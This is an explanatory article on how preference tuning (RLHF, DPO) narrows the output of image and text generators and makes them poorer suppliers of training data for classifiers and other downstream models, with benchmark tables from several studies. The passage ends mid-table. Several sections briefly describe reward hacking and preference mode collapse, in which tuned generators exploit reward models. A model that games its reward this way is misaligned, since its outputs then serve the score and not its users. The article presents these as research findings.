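# Preference-tuned generators as suppliers of data and inputs to other models

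## What preference tuning changes and what a downstream model needs

Developers usually finish a generative model of text, images or video with *preference tuning*, which trains it further towards outputs that people prefer, or that a model of their choices scores highly. Many of these outputs never reach a person. Engineers train classifiers on generated pictures, pass generated text to other programs, and let robot controllers practise inside generated video. In such pipelines, the *generator* supplies material that a *downstream model* trains on or takes as input while it runs. Preference tuning fits the generator to human viewers and readers, but may not fit it to a downstream model.

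Qwen-Image, which Alibaba released in August 2025, ranked well with human voters but produced poor training data for an image classifier. On AI Arena, a voting site, visitors see two images that unnamed generators made from the same prompt and choose the better one. Qwen-Image ranked third of six, behind two closed commercial systems, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). (Qwen-Image's developers built the site, though each generator went through at least 10,000 comparisons.) In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-Image to make pictures for 200 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained a classifier on only those pictures and tested it on real photographs, where it labelled 9.9% correctly. The same classifier reached 45.5% when trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from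 2022, and 73.0% when trained on real photographs.

These numbers do not show that preference tuning caused the damage, because the two generators differ in almost every other way too. But the mathematics of tuning gives a reason to expect some damage of this kind.

### From comparisons to a score

Tuning starts from a generator that already works. For a language model, this is a network that has learned to continue text and then to imitate example answers. Qwen-Image had just been trained on hand-picked images, which its developers required to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The generator at this point becomes the *reference model*. People then compare outputs. Qwen-Image's developers made several images from the same prompt with different random seeds, and annotators picked the best and the worst. Comparisons are easier to collect than examples of good work because someone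 who could not write a good summary can often tell which of two is better.

To turn comparisons into a score, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assigns each output y a hidden score r(y) and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two outputs with equal scores split the raters evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better output 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out. (The Elo ratings of chess, which AI Arena also uses, rest on the same formula with another scale.) The model keeps a single score per output, and this loses something. A population that hardly cares and a population that divides into two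 camps with strong, opposite tastes may both vote 60 to 40, and both then yield the same gap.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of a winning output y_w and a losing output y_l for the same prompt x. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Each step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with the strongest push on pairs the model ranked in the wrong order.

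The generator then trains against the score. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) over the generator's outputs − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the generator under training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs of π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for subtracting the divergence in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it trained on, and without the penalty the generator may collapse to single high-scoring answers.

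A generator that leaves the region where the reward model is accurate may produce high-scoring outputs that no rater would like, which is called *reward hacking*. Qwen-Image's classifier had a different problem. A reward model could predict human votes perfectly, leaving nothing to hack, and still score images by a standard that has little to do with how useful they are for training a classifier.

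The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In current language models, it is one stage of training among several. Lambert describes recipes that include many rounds of tuning and further reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Finished commercial models are therefore shaped by more than human preferences, so they are poorly suited to studying preference tuning alone.

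### The closed form and what β does

The objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before they applied it to language models. For each prompt,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the tuned probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). Tuning re-weights what the reference model already produces. An output that the reference model never produces stays at zero however high its score, so a perfectly tuned generator contains no kind of picture that the reference model lacked.

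β sets how steep the re-weighting is, and its unit is the unit of reward: if one output scores higher than another by exactly β, tuning multiplies the odds between them by e, about 2.7. With a large β the generator stays near the reference model and gains little reward. With a small β it concentrates on the highest scores. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, list the price of a small β for image generators as lower diversity, possible instability in training and more exposure to reward hacking.

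*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the closed form to skip the reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The term with Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it drops out of any gap between two scores. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that involves only the generator, the reference model and the pairs:

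−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

DPO uses the generator's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. It has the same optimum as RLHF, so whatever the closed-form solution implies about β applies to both.

DPO had to be adapted for image generators. Most of them are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and calculating the exact probability of a finished picture takes too much computation. Diffusion-DPO uses denoising error instead. It trains the generator to be better than the reference model at removing noise from preferred pictures, and relatively worse at removing it from rejected ones. Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences* describes tuning Stable Diffusion XL this way on a collection of human choices between two images. Labellers then preferred the tuned version about two thirds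 of the time. Qwen-Image had most of its reinforcement learning through the same kind of objective, followed by a smaller round in which a reward model scored groups of images and training favoured those above their group's average. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on human-annotated pairs to match a newer generator to "human aesthetic preferences".

### A slight majority becomes a near-monopoly

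Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B. The reference model produces each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The tuned odds of A against B are the reference odds, 1 to 1, times exp(0.405/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A appears 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 4.05, the odds are about 58 to 1, and A appears about 98% of the time.

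*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers y, the optimal tuned probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). According to the paper, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for language models, so tuning raises p to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both outputs equal probability, the more popular output's share after tuning is as follows:

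| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The 52% row is the most worrying for anyone who wants variety, because a split that close may be pure chance. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that a reader likes about equally, and argue that the optimal model would nearly always pick one of them. This is a little overstated, because an exact tie preserves the reference model's proportions, and a slight preference has that effect only when β is very small. But slight preferences will be common across thousands of word choices or picture layouts.

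The result also depends on the reference model. If it produces A only 10% of the time and the same 60% of raters prefer A, tuning raises A to about 86% with β = 0.1 but only to 14% with β = 1. So even β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only when the reference model produces A half the time.

Sharpening is useful where raters disagree by mistake, because a generator that follows the majority then cleans up the data. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and much of that seems to be error. Sharpening does harm where raters' disagreement or indifference reflects real variety that a downstream model needs.

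There is an apparent conflict in this literature about the penalty. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term for the loss of variety, while Rafailov and colleagues describe the same term as protecting it. Both are right about different parts of it. Written out,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π),

where the entropy H(π) measures how widely the generator spreads its outputs, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) measures how improbable those outputs are under the reference model. Subtracting the penalty therefore rewards spread and punishes strangeness, both with the weight β. A developer who lowers β to give the reward more effect also shrinks the reward for spread. Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a weight of its own, α. The optimum becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α), and at α = 1 the votes enter without sharpening. In their experiments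 a large α eventually cost quality, and the best settings lay somewhere between ordinary DPO and α = 1.

All this describes an optimum that a real training run stops short of, and a network may miss it in ways the formula does not cover. The usual range of β also applies to language models. In the image version, β multiplies a difference between squared denoising errors, so the values reported for image generators are not on the same scale. In both versions, the lower the β, the more consistently the model follows a small preference.

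### One good picture and a good collection

Raters compare two outputs for the same prompt, and the reward model scores one output at a time, so neither evaluates the generator's outputs as a whole. A thousand copies of one excellent picture get the same average reward as a thousand different pictures of equal quality. In the objective above, only the penalty depends on how varied the outputs are.

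Adamkiewicz and colleagues separate *sample realism* from *distribution realism*. A picture has sample realism if it could pass for a real photograph, and a collection has distribution realism if it varies as much and in the same ways as real photographs do. A generator that produces the same flawless side view for every goldfish request has sample realism but lacks distribution realism. *Narrowing* means that a generator's output varies less than real data, or less than the output of its own reference model.

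Two measures quantify the distinction. Both convert each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, so that similar images lie close together, and draw a small neighbourhood around each real image. *Density* counts how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods. *Coverage* is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. The thousand identical goldfish would score high on density, because they lie close to a few real photographs, and close to zero on coverage.

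The closed form makes it plausible that tuning would reduce a generator's variety. If 60% of raters prefer a goldfish centred on a plain background to one half hidden by weed, the optimal generator at a small β will rarely produce the half-hidden fish, even though every choice the raters made was reasonable. Experiments are needed to show whether real image generators lose variety for this reason or had already lost it before tuning.

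### What the downstream model needs

Narrowing does not hurt every downstream model equally, because they consume a generator's output in different ways.

A model that takes the output as *training data* needs coverage of real variation. A classifier has to learn where one category ends and the next begins, and it learns this from awkward pictures, such as an out-of-focus goldfish seen from above in a bag at a fair. The proportions need not match the world's, and an engineer may well want to overrepresent rare cases, but the classifier can't learn from cases that never appear in the data. The labels also have to be right. Because the prompt usually serves as the label, good prompt-following has some value.

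Other models take the output as *run-time input*. They act on a single output, so it must contain the information they need in a form they can use. For example, a program that reconstructs a chair in 3D from several generated views works out depth from small shifts between them. It needs *geometric consistency*, meaning that all the views agree with a single 3D scene. A person who looks at the views one after another may find each of them attractive and never notice that a leg has moved. Similarly, if a language model summarises a report for another program, fluent phrasing adds little, while a missing figure may ruin the result.

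Variety can also matter at run time, when the downstream program collects many attempts and keeps any that pass a check. Slocum and colleagues tested this with math problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of up to 128 attempts was right. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems of a grade-school set, their more varied version beat it by 10% when all 128 attempts were used. Many of ordinary DPO's attempts repeated solutions it had already tried. The better generator therefore depends on how many attempts the downstream program will read and how hard the problems are.

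Generated video can also serve as a simulated environment. A *world model* predicts what an agent, such as a robot, will observe after an action, and the agent can be trained or tested inside those predictions. The predictions must show what each action would actually cause, even a clumsy one. If the gripper closes two centimetres beside the cup, the cup has to stay on the table. A video in which the cup rises anyway may well please a viewer who asked for a robot picking up a cup, but a controller trained on it learns that a careless grasp succeeds. Coverage matters here too, because the predictions have to hold for the whole range of actions the agent might try.

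Human votes have some bearing on each of these needs. Raters notice a dog with five legs, for example, and that error also matters to a classifier. But they can't detect faults in the collection as a whole, in the consistency between images, or in the link between an action and its result, because they aren't shown any of these.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Showing that people like a generator and that it is a bad supplier does not show that preference tuning made it a bad one. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

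The strongest claim is that preference tuning *causes* a fault. To support it, an experimenter would compare one generator before and after tuning, change nothing else, and find that the downstream model does worse with the tuned version. Salesforce's comparison of Stable Diffusion XL with its tuned version has this design, but it measured human votes. Measuring a downstream model's accuracy instead would address the claim directly.

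Tuning may instead fail to correct a fault that was already there. The walls in a video generator's output may bend as much after tuning as before, because no rater marked it down for that. The before-and-after comparison then shows neither loss nor gain. The closed form also allows for this case, since re-weighting cannot supply what the reference model never produces.

The remaining claim is that scores of human appeal do not predict usefulness. This claim is about measurement and could be true even if no generator had ever been tuned on preferences. The evidence for it comes from comparing two rankings of the same generators, one by appeal and one by how well a downstream model performs with their output. Qwen-Image's 9.9% is evidence of this kind, but it is incomplete because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not among the six models compared on AI Arena, though few viewers would doubt that Qwen-Image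 makes the better-looking pictures.

The claims also imply different repairs. If tuning causes the fault, an engineer can go back to the reference model, or tune again with a larger β or a separate weight on entropy. If tuning only fails to correct the fault, going back won't help, and the generator needs a training signal that penalizes it. If appeal scores do not predict usefulness, the engineer should choose generators by testing them on the downstream task rather than by leaderboard rank. That test is worth running whichever of the other claims is true.

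## Testing an image generator by the classifiers it trains

The most direct way to judge an image generator as a supplier of training data is to train a model on its images and test that model on real photographs. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) turned this idea into a standard score. A full version of the test has five steps.

1. Choose categories for which labelled photographs exist, and generate the same number of images for each.
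2. Train a standard classifier from scratch on the generated images alone.
3. Test it on real photographs. The share it labels correctly is the *synthetic-to-real accuracy*.
4. For comparison, train the same classifier on an equal number of real photographs and give it the same test.
5. Reverse the test: give generated images to the classifier that trained on real photographs.

The reverse test checks images one at a time, so five hundred near-copies of one convincing goldfish would pass. A classifier trained on those copies would fail to recognize most real goldfish, so the forward test exposes a lack of variety that the reverse test cannot detect.

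Ravuri and Vinyals tried the forward test on BigGAN-deep, one of the best image generators of its day. A classifier trained on its images scored 27.9 percentage points lower than one trained on real photographs. Generators of other designs did much better, and the usual measures of image quality did not predict these differences. Nobody had tuned these generators on human preferences, so even without preference tuning, a generator can produce images that look good but train classifiers poorly.

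A generator can also do well on the test. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) gave Google's generator Imagen further training on ImageNet itself. A classifier trained on the resulting images labelled 69.24% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the accuracy of one trained on real photographs. Off-the-shelf generators have not had this extra training.

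### Thirteen generators on the same 200 categories

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen openly available generators from 2022 to 2025. Each generator made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, from prompts that gave only the category's name. For each generator, the researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on its 100,000 images and tested how well the network labeled 50 real photographs per category. They also used generated images to choose which version of the network to keep from training, so they used real photographs only in the final test.

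They set the *guidance scale* to 2.0 for all generators. Guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each denoising step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler uses

prediction without prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

With w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Strong guidance tends to give clean, typical images with little variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose a low w to keep some variety.

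The table shows ten of the thirteen generators. The other three are faster, distilled versions of generators in the table.

| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
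| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

No later generator matched the one from 2022, and the newest came last by a wide margin, but the decline was less consistent than the paper describes. Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat both of the 2023 generators by almost nine points, and Lumina 2.0 beat two from the year before. Six of the ten generators also belong to a single product line, so the table contains fewer independent cases than rows.

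Classifiers also tended to be less accurate when their training images came from generators that followed prompts better. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured prompt-following with GenEval, which checks whether an image has the objects, colours and positions the prompt asks for, and with CLIPScore, a more general measure of agreement between image and text. The pattern held on both measures, for ResNet-50 and three other kinds of network.

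Classification is a fairly forgiving task because the classifier doesn't have to locate the object. The researchers therefore trained two other kinds of model on images from five of the generators. A detector draws a box around each object, and its score, average precision (AP), is higher when the boxes are in the right place. A segmentation model marks the object's pixels. Its score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the overlap between the marked and correct areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories. SAM3, an existing segmentation model, supplied the boxes and outlines for both generated and real images.

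Detectors reached an AP of 20.2 when trained on real images, 11.9 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 on images from Qwen-Image. The mIoU scores for segmentation, in the same order, were 75.2, 49.3 and 12.6. Stable Diffusion 3.0, Flux-dev and Lumina 2.0 fell in between on both tasks. Qwen-Image's pictures gave poor results even though the detector and the segmentation model both started from a network already trained on ImageNet. These experiments reused the pictures from the classification test, so they are not a fresh sample of each generator's output, but they show that the problem extends beyond classifiers.

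### High scores on generated test images

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures labelled 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures correctly, but only 9.9% of real photographs. So it had learned the categories as Qwen-Image draws them. Newer generators tend to put the object in the middle of the frame, against a blurred or plain background. If every goldfish is an orange shape in the centre, a classifier can separate goldfish from the other 199 categories without learning what a goldfish looks like from above or in murky water.

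Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures were harder to classify, at 79.6%, and more useful for training. But harder pictures are not always more useful. The classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures had the lowest score of all on that generator's pictures and did only moderately well on real ones. The difficulty of generated pictures may come partly from useful variety and partly from pictures that show the wrong thing.

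In the reverse test, classifiers trained on real photographs labelled generated images well, and did increasingly well on images from newer generators. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, found the same with the more recent generators FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and a later version of Qwen-Image. They generated 60,000 small images in the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and varied the scene, camera angle, lighting and action in the prompts. The best of 17 classifiers trained only on real photographs labelled 96.86% of the generated images correctly.

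Khan and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on the generated images, and 16 of the 17 got worse at classifying real photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 93.66% to 52.02%. Further training on almost any new data can overwrite what a network has already learned, which is not a concern when training from scratch. The drop therefore reflects both ordinary forgetting and any flaws in the images.

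Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that no set of generated test images, however large, can reveal the problem. Suppose that some real images lie in a region where the generator never produces anything. Two classifiers can agree on every image the generator will ever make and still give opposite answers throughout that region, so no test on generated images can tell them apart.

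To show that a classifier can do well on generated images and fail on real ones, Odunlami and colleagues used four recent generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears. They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with swapped labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. They acknowledge that ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier.

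They can give a guarantee if similar images must get similar scores. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, positive for one category and negative for the other, and let f*(x) be the true log-odds of the two categories. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, and f* by at most L*. If the classifier labels a generated image x correctly, it must also be right about every image closer to x than

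r(x) = min(|f(x)|/L, |f*(x)|/L*),

because neither f nor f* can change sign within that distance. The classifier's error on real images, beyond the unavoidable minimum, is then at most the share of real images that lie outside all these neighbourhoods. The assumption is hard to check for a real network, but the result makes the need for variety precise: as many real images as possible should have a generated image nearby.

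An engineer who has chosen a generator can still use its images as test images to compare classifiers. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on each generator's images and found that designs with fewer errors on generated images usually made fewer on real ones. For Qwen-Image, errors on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in errors on real ones. Comparing generators by errors on generated images would be a mistake, since Qwen-Image would come first in the table above.

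### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced density and coverage, neither of which requires training a classifier. Suppose there are N real images X₁ to X_N and M generated images Y₁ to Y_M, all converted to lists of numbers. The neighbourhood of each real image Xᵢ is a ball Bᵢ that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. Then

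density = (1/kM) · Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[Yⱼ lies in Bᵢ],

coverage = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[at least one Yⱼ lies in Bᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Density is thus the average number of balls that a generated image falls into, divided by k.

With four real images, eight generated ones and k = 1, density is 8/8 = 1 and coverage is 1/4 = 0.25 if all eight generated images fall into the same ball and no other. If each ball instead contains two different generated images, coverage rises to 1 but density is still 1, so density does not show whether a generator repeats itself. Density can also exceed 1, because balls overlap where real images are close together. If all eight generated images fell where two balls overlap, density would be 2 and coverage 0.5.

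A perfect generator would have an expected density of 1 but an expected coverage below 1. In the example, a ball contains no generated image only if the nearest of the other eleven images is one of the three real ones, which has a probability of 3/11. Eight images from a perfect generator would therefore cover about 73% of the balls on average. With large, equal numbers of real and generated images, the expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2^k. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5, which gives about 0.97.

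When Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured their generators this way, classifiers were more accurate on real photographs when the generator that supplied their training images had lower density and higher coverage. Many of the generators that produced the least accurate classifiers had high density and low coverage, as would be expected if their output had narrowed. Sana, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both, which suggests a different fault, that their images are too unlike real photographs. Stable Diffusion XL, for instance, often produces something like an illustration when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

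Both measures have weaknesses. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports that density is biased and unstable with 10,000 samples or fewer. It also describes a simulation in which coverage stayed at 1 while the generated data became more varied. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 100,000 samples, which should avoid the problem with density.

### Shapes, textures and fine detail

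Low coverage shows that something is missing from a set of images but not what. To find out, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed information from the images and repeated the test. If the removed information was the faulty part, classifiers trained on generated images should come closer to those trained on real ones.

To isolate shape, they converted each image to a depth map, which records only how far away each point seems to be, and trained and tested a ResNet-50 on these maps. To isolate texture, they used BagNet, a classifier that sees the image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. A patch that small may well show a dog's fur but can't show its outline. The gap between real and generated training data was consistently smaller with depth maps than with patches or full images, which implies that the generated shapes are better than the textures.

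The frequency test works in a similar way. Low frequencies are the gradual changes of brightness across an image, and high frequencies are its edges and fine grain. Filtering also removes useful information from real photographs, so the accuracy of a classifier trained on them fell from 73.0% to 64.5% with only low frequencies and to 51.6% with only high ones. Classifiers trained on generated images did relatively well with low frequencies, but with high frequencies they fell much further behind those trained on real photographs.

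These tests locate the problem but don't fully identify it. The textures may be wrong, or each may be right but come in too few varieties, and a patch classifier would perform worse in either case. Another network, Depth Anything V2, estimates the depth maps, and it may smooth over odd shapes in generated images, making the shapes look better than they are.

### What detailed captions repair

The prompts so far contained only a category's name, so the generator determined everything else in the image. Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated their experiments with detailed captions. They used GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model that accepts images, to describe the foreground, background and visible objects in each real training photograph in two or three sentences. They then prompted the generator with the category name followed by the caption.

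Accuracy on real photographs rose, most for the generators that had done badly with names alone. Coverage rose, while density fell. Shapes and low frequencies improved clearly, but textures and high frequencies hardly did. A caption can specify a golden retriever seen from below in falling snow, but it can't correct how the generator renders fur. The number of different captions also mattered. With 100 captions per category and five images made from each, the generators that depended most on captions lost more than those that had done well with names.

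Captions of real photographs are a best case, because anyone who can write them already has the photographs and could train on those instead. The captions also give the generator information about how real images vary. Five hundred captions of goldfish photographs include the backgrounds, angles and companions found in the collection, in roughly the right proportions. Someone with only a list of categories has to get that information elsewhere, for instance by using a language model to generate descriptions of 500 scenes.

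*Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) tested this more realistic option on 100 ImageNet categories with 500 images each. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs reached 77.1% accuracy. When it was trained on images generated from short prompts such as "a photo of a goldfish", it reached 52.1% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45.1% with the base version of FLUX.2-klein, a generator from 2026. Captions of real photographs raised these figures to 57.3% and 63.0%, reversing the order of the two generators. Descriptions that a language model wrote from the category name and a few hints about scene and viewpoint gave 50.2% and 42.9%, slightly worse than the short prompts.

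So the newer generator makes better use of detailed instructions, but only if they contain information about real photographs. Invented detail adds some variety, but apparently not a useful kind. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, likewise found that methods for adding variety during generation can produce images outside the range of real data.

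### Newer generators and weaker guidance

*Fast and Useful* also comes closest to replicating the decline, but qualifies it. Bartkowiak and colleagues varied the guidance scale for each generator, using short prompts throughout. The table shows accuracy on real photographs, with the guidance scale in brackets.

| Generator | Stronger guidance | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.9% (7.5) | 52.1% (2) |
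| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% (7.5) | 49.8% (1) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28.6% (5) | 32.0% (2) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 21.1% (3.5) | 44.9% (1) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% (3.5) | 30.6% (1) |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 23.6% (4) | 45.1% (1) |
| Z-Image | 17.6% (default) | 45.6% (1) |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks first in both columns, so the ranking partly holds, but the gaps between generators change. Stable Diffusion 1.5 leads Z-Image by 15 points with stronger guidance and by less than 7 with the best settings. Changing the guidance alone moved Z-Image's result by 28 points, which is larger than the gap between most pairs of generators in the earlier study.

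This also weakens the case for using a single guidance scale for every model, because the same value can suit one model better than another. A scale of 2.0 was the better of the two settings tried for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but FLUX.2-klein's base version gave 34.8% at 2 and 45.1% at 1. FLUX.1-dev does not use the scale in the formula above; its network takes the number as an input and imitates the effect of guidance. Part of the decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found therefore probably comes from holding the scale constant. How large a part is unclear for Qwen-Image, which Bartkowiak and colleagues did not test.

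The training recipe also affects classifier accuracy. When Bartkowiak and colleagues switched to a reconstruction of the earlier study's recipe, accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 68.1% for classifiers trained on real photographs, and from 49.8% to 39.7% for those trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

The choice matters less to an engineer who already has real data. When a classifier was trained only on generated images, reducing Stable Diffusion 1.5's guidance from 7.5 to 2 raised its score by about 19 points, compared with 0.6 points when the training data also included 500 real photographs per category.

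### Predicting the result without training a classifier

Training a classifier for every generator and setting takes a lot of computation, so a measure that predicted the result with less would be useful. Bartkowiak and colleagues compared about two dozen measures across 186 sets of generated images, all made from short prompts. Within each family of related generators, they ranked the sets by each measure and by classifier accuracy, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

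*Recall* did best, at 0.87. It resembles coverage, but draws the balls around generated images and counts the real images that fall inside. Coverage reached only 0.30 or 0.63, depending on which network turned the images into numbers, and density came out at −0.59. Coverage did worse than recall even though Naeem and colleagues designed it as an improvement. They argued that varied but unrealistic images have large balls around them and so inflate recall. Perhaps classifiers also benefit from variety that isn't quite realistic, which would help explain recall's better result.

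The share of high-frequency detail in the images had no relation to accuracy (0.01). This is consistent with the filter tests, because an image can contain the right amount of fine detail even when the detail itself is wrong.

Image sets that scored higher on human appeal tended to train worse classifiers. The correlation was −0.46 for an aesthetic score and −0.55 for PickScore, which predicts which image people would choose. Among sets with similar recall, however, the relation disappeared for PickScore and became slightly positive for the aesthetic score. Attractive images do not seem to harm a classifier in themselves. In these sets, they mostly came from settings that also produced little variety.

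Recall is not a safe substitute for the full test either. Two families supplied 153 of the 186 sets, and recall's agreement with accuracy was only 0.20 among the twelve sets from Stable Diffusion XL. Bartkowiak and colleagues still recommend training the classifier.

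## Separating preference tuning from other causes of narrow images

Qwen-Image differs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its training data, captions, network design and size, as well as in preference tuning. Some newer generators are also *distilled*, meaning trained to imitate a slower generator in fewer steps. Any of these changes could make a generator's images less varied, so a decline in variety between 2022 and 2025 does not show which of them caused it.

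### The missing experiment

The before-and-after comparison described earlier is a fair test if the base model and its tuned version generate the same number of images per category, with the same prompts, random seeds, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale. If classifiers trained on the two sets then differ in performance on real photographs by more than the variation between repeated runs, tuning caused the gap.

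A third version of the generator, trained in the ordinary way on only the preferred images, would help. Preference tuning exposes a generator to new images, which could change its output even if nobody had ranked them.

Suitable pairs already exist. One is Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Salesforce's tuned version of it. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes two more, from two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3, each with and without DPO. The developers put the tuning into a small set of added weights and had people compare the images for 128 prompts. An experimenter could scale such weights down to apply a half or a quarter of the tuning, and test whether a classifier's accuracy falls as the tuning gets stronger.

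But no published study appears to have trained classifiers on the images of such a pair, which would directly test the claim that preference tuning makes image generators worse suppliers of training data. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), for example, compares SDXL with several DPO versions by scoring their images for appeal and agreement with the prompt. It also reports that DPO can spoil images without narrowing their range, because training the model away from rejected images can degrade the preferred ones too, until the output is saturated or distorted. An experimenter who found a drop in classifier accuracy would therefore also have to measure coverage before attributing the drop to narrower images.

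### Variety before and after tuning

The evidence on variety is better. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev in several ways and compared each result with the original. They use the term *preference mode collapse* for cases where a tuned generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as one glossy style or nearly identical faces. They class it as reward hacking and attribute it to biases in reward models, although the closed form predicts some narrowing even with an unbiased reward model.

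Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four kinds of variation, each with its own measure:

- *Face similarity* is the average similarity between all pairs of generated portraits, according to a face-recognition network. Lower values mean more variety.
- *Style coverage* matches each generated painting to the closest one in a collection of real paintings. It estimates what share of the collection an unlimited number of generated paintings would match, and divides this by the same estimate for other real paintings.
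- *Layout variation* is 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt.
- *Tonal variation* adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

The reward model in the table is HPS-v2.1, which predicts human choices between images. D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' own method.

| Generator | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variation | Tonal variation | HPS-v2.1 score |
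|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
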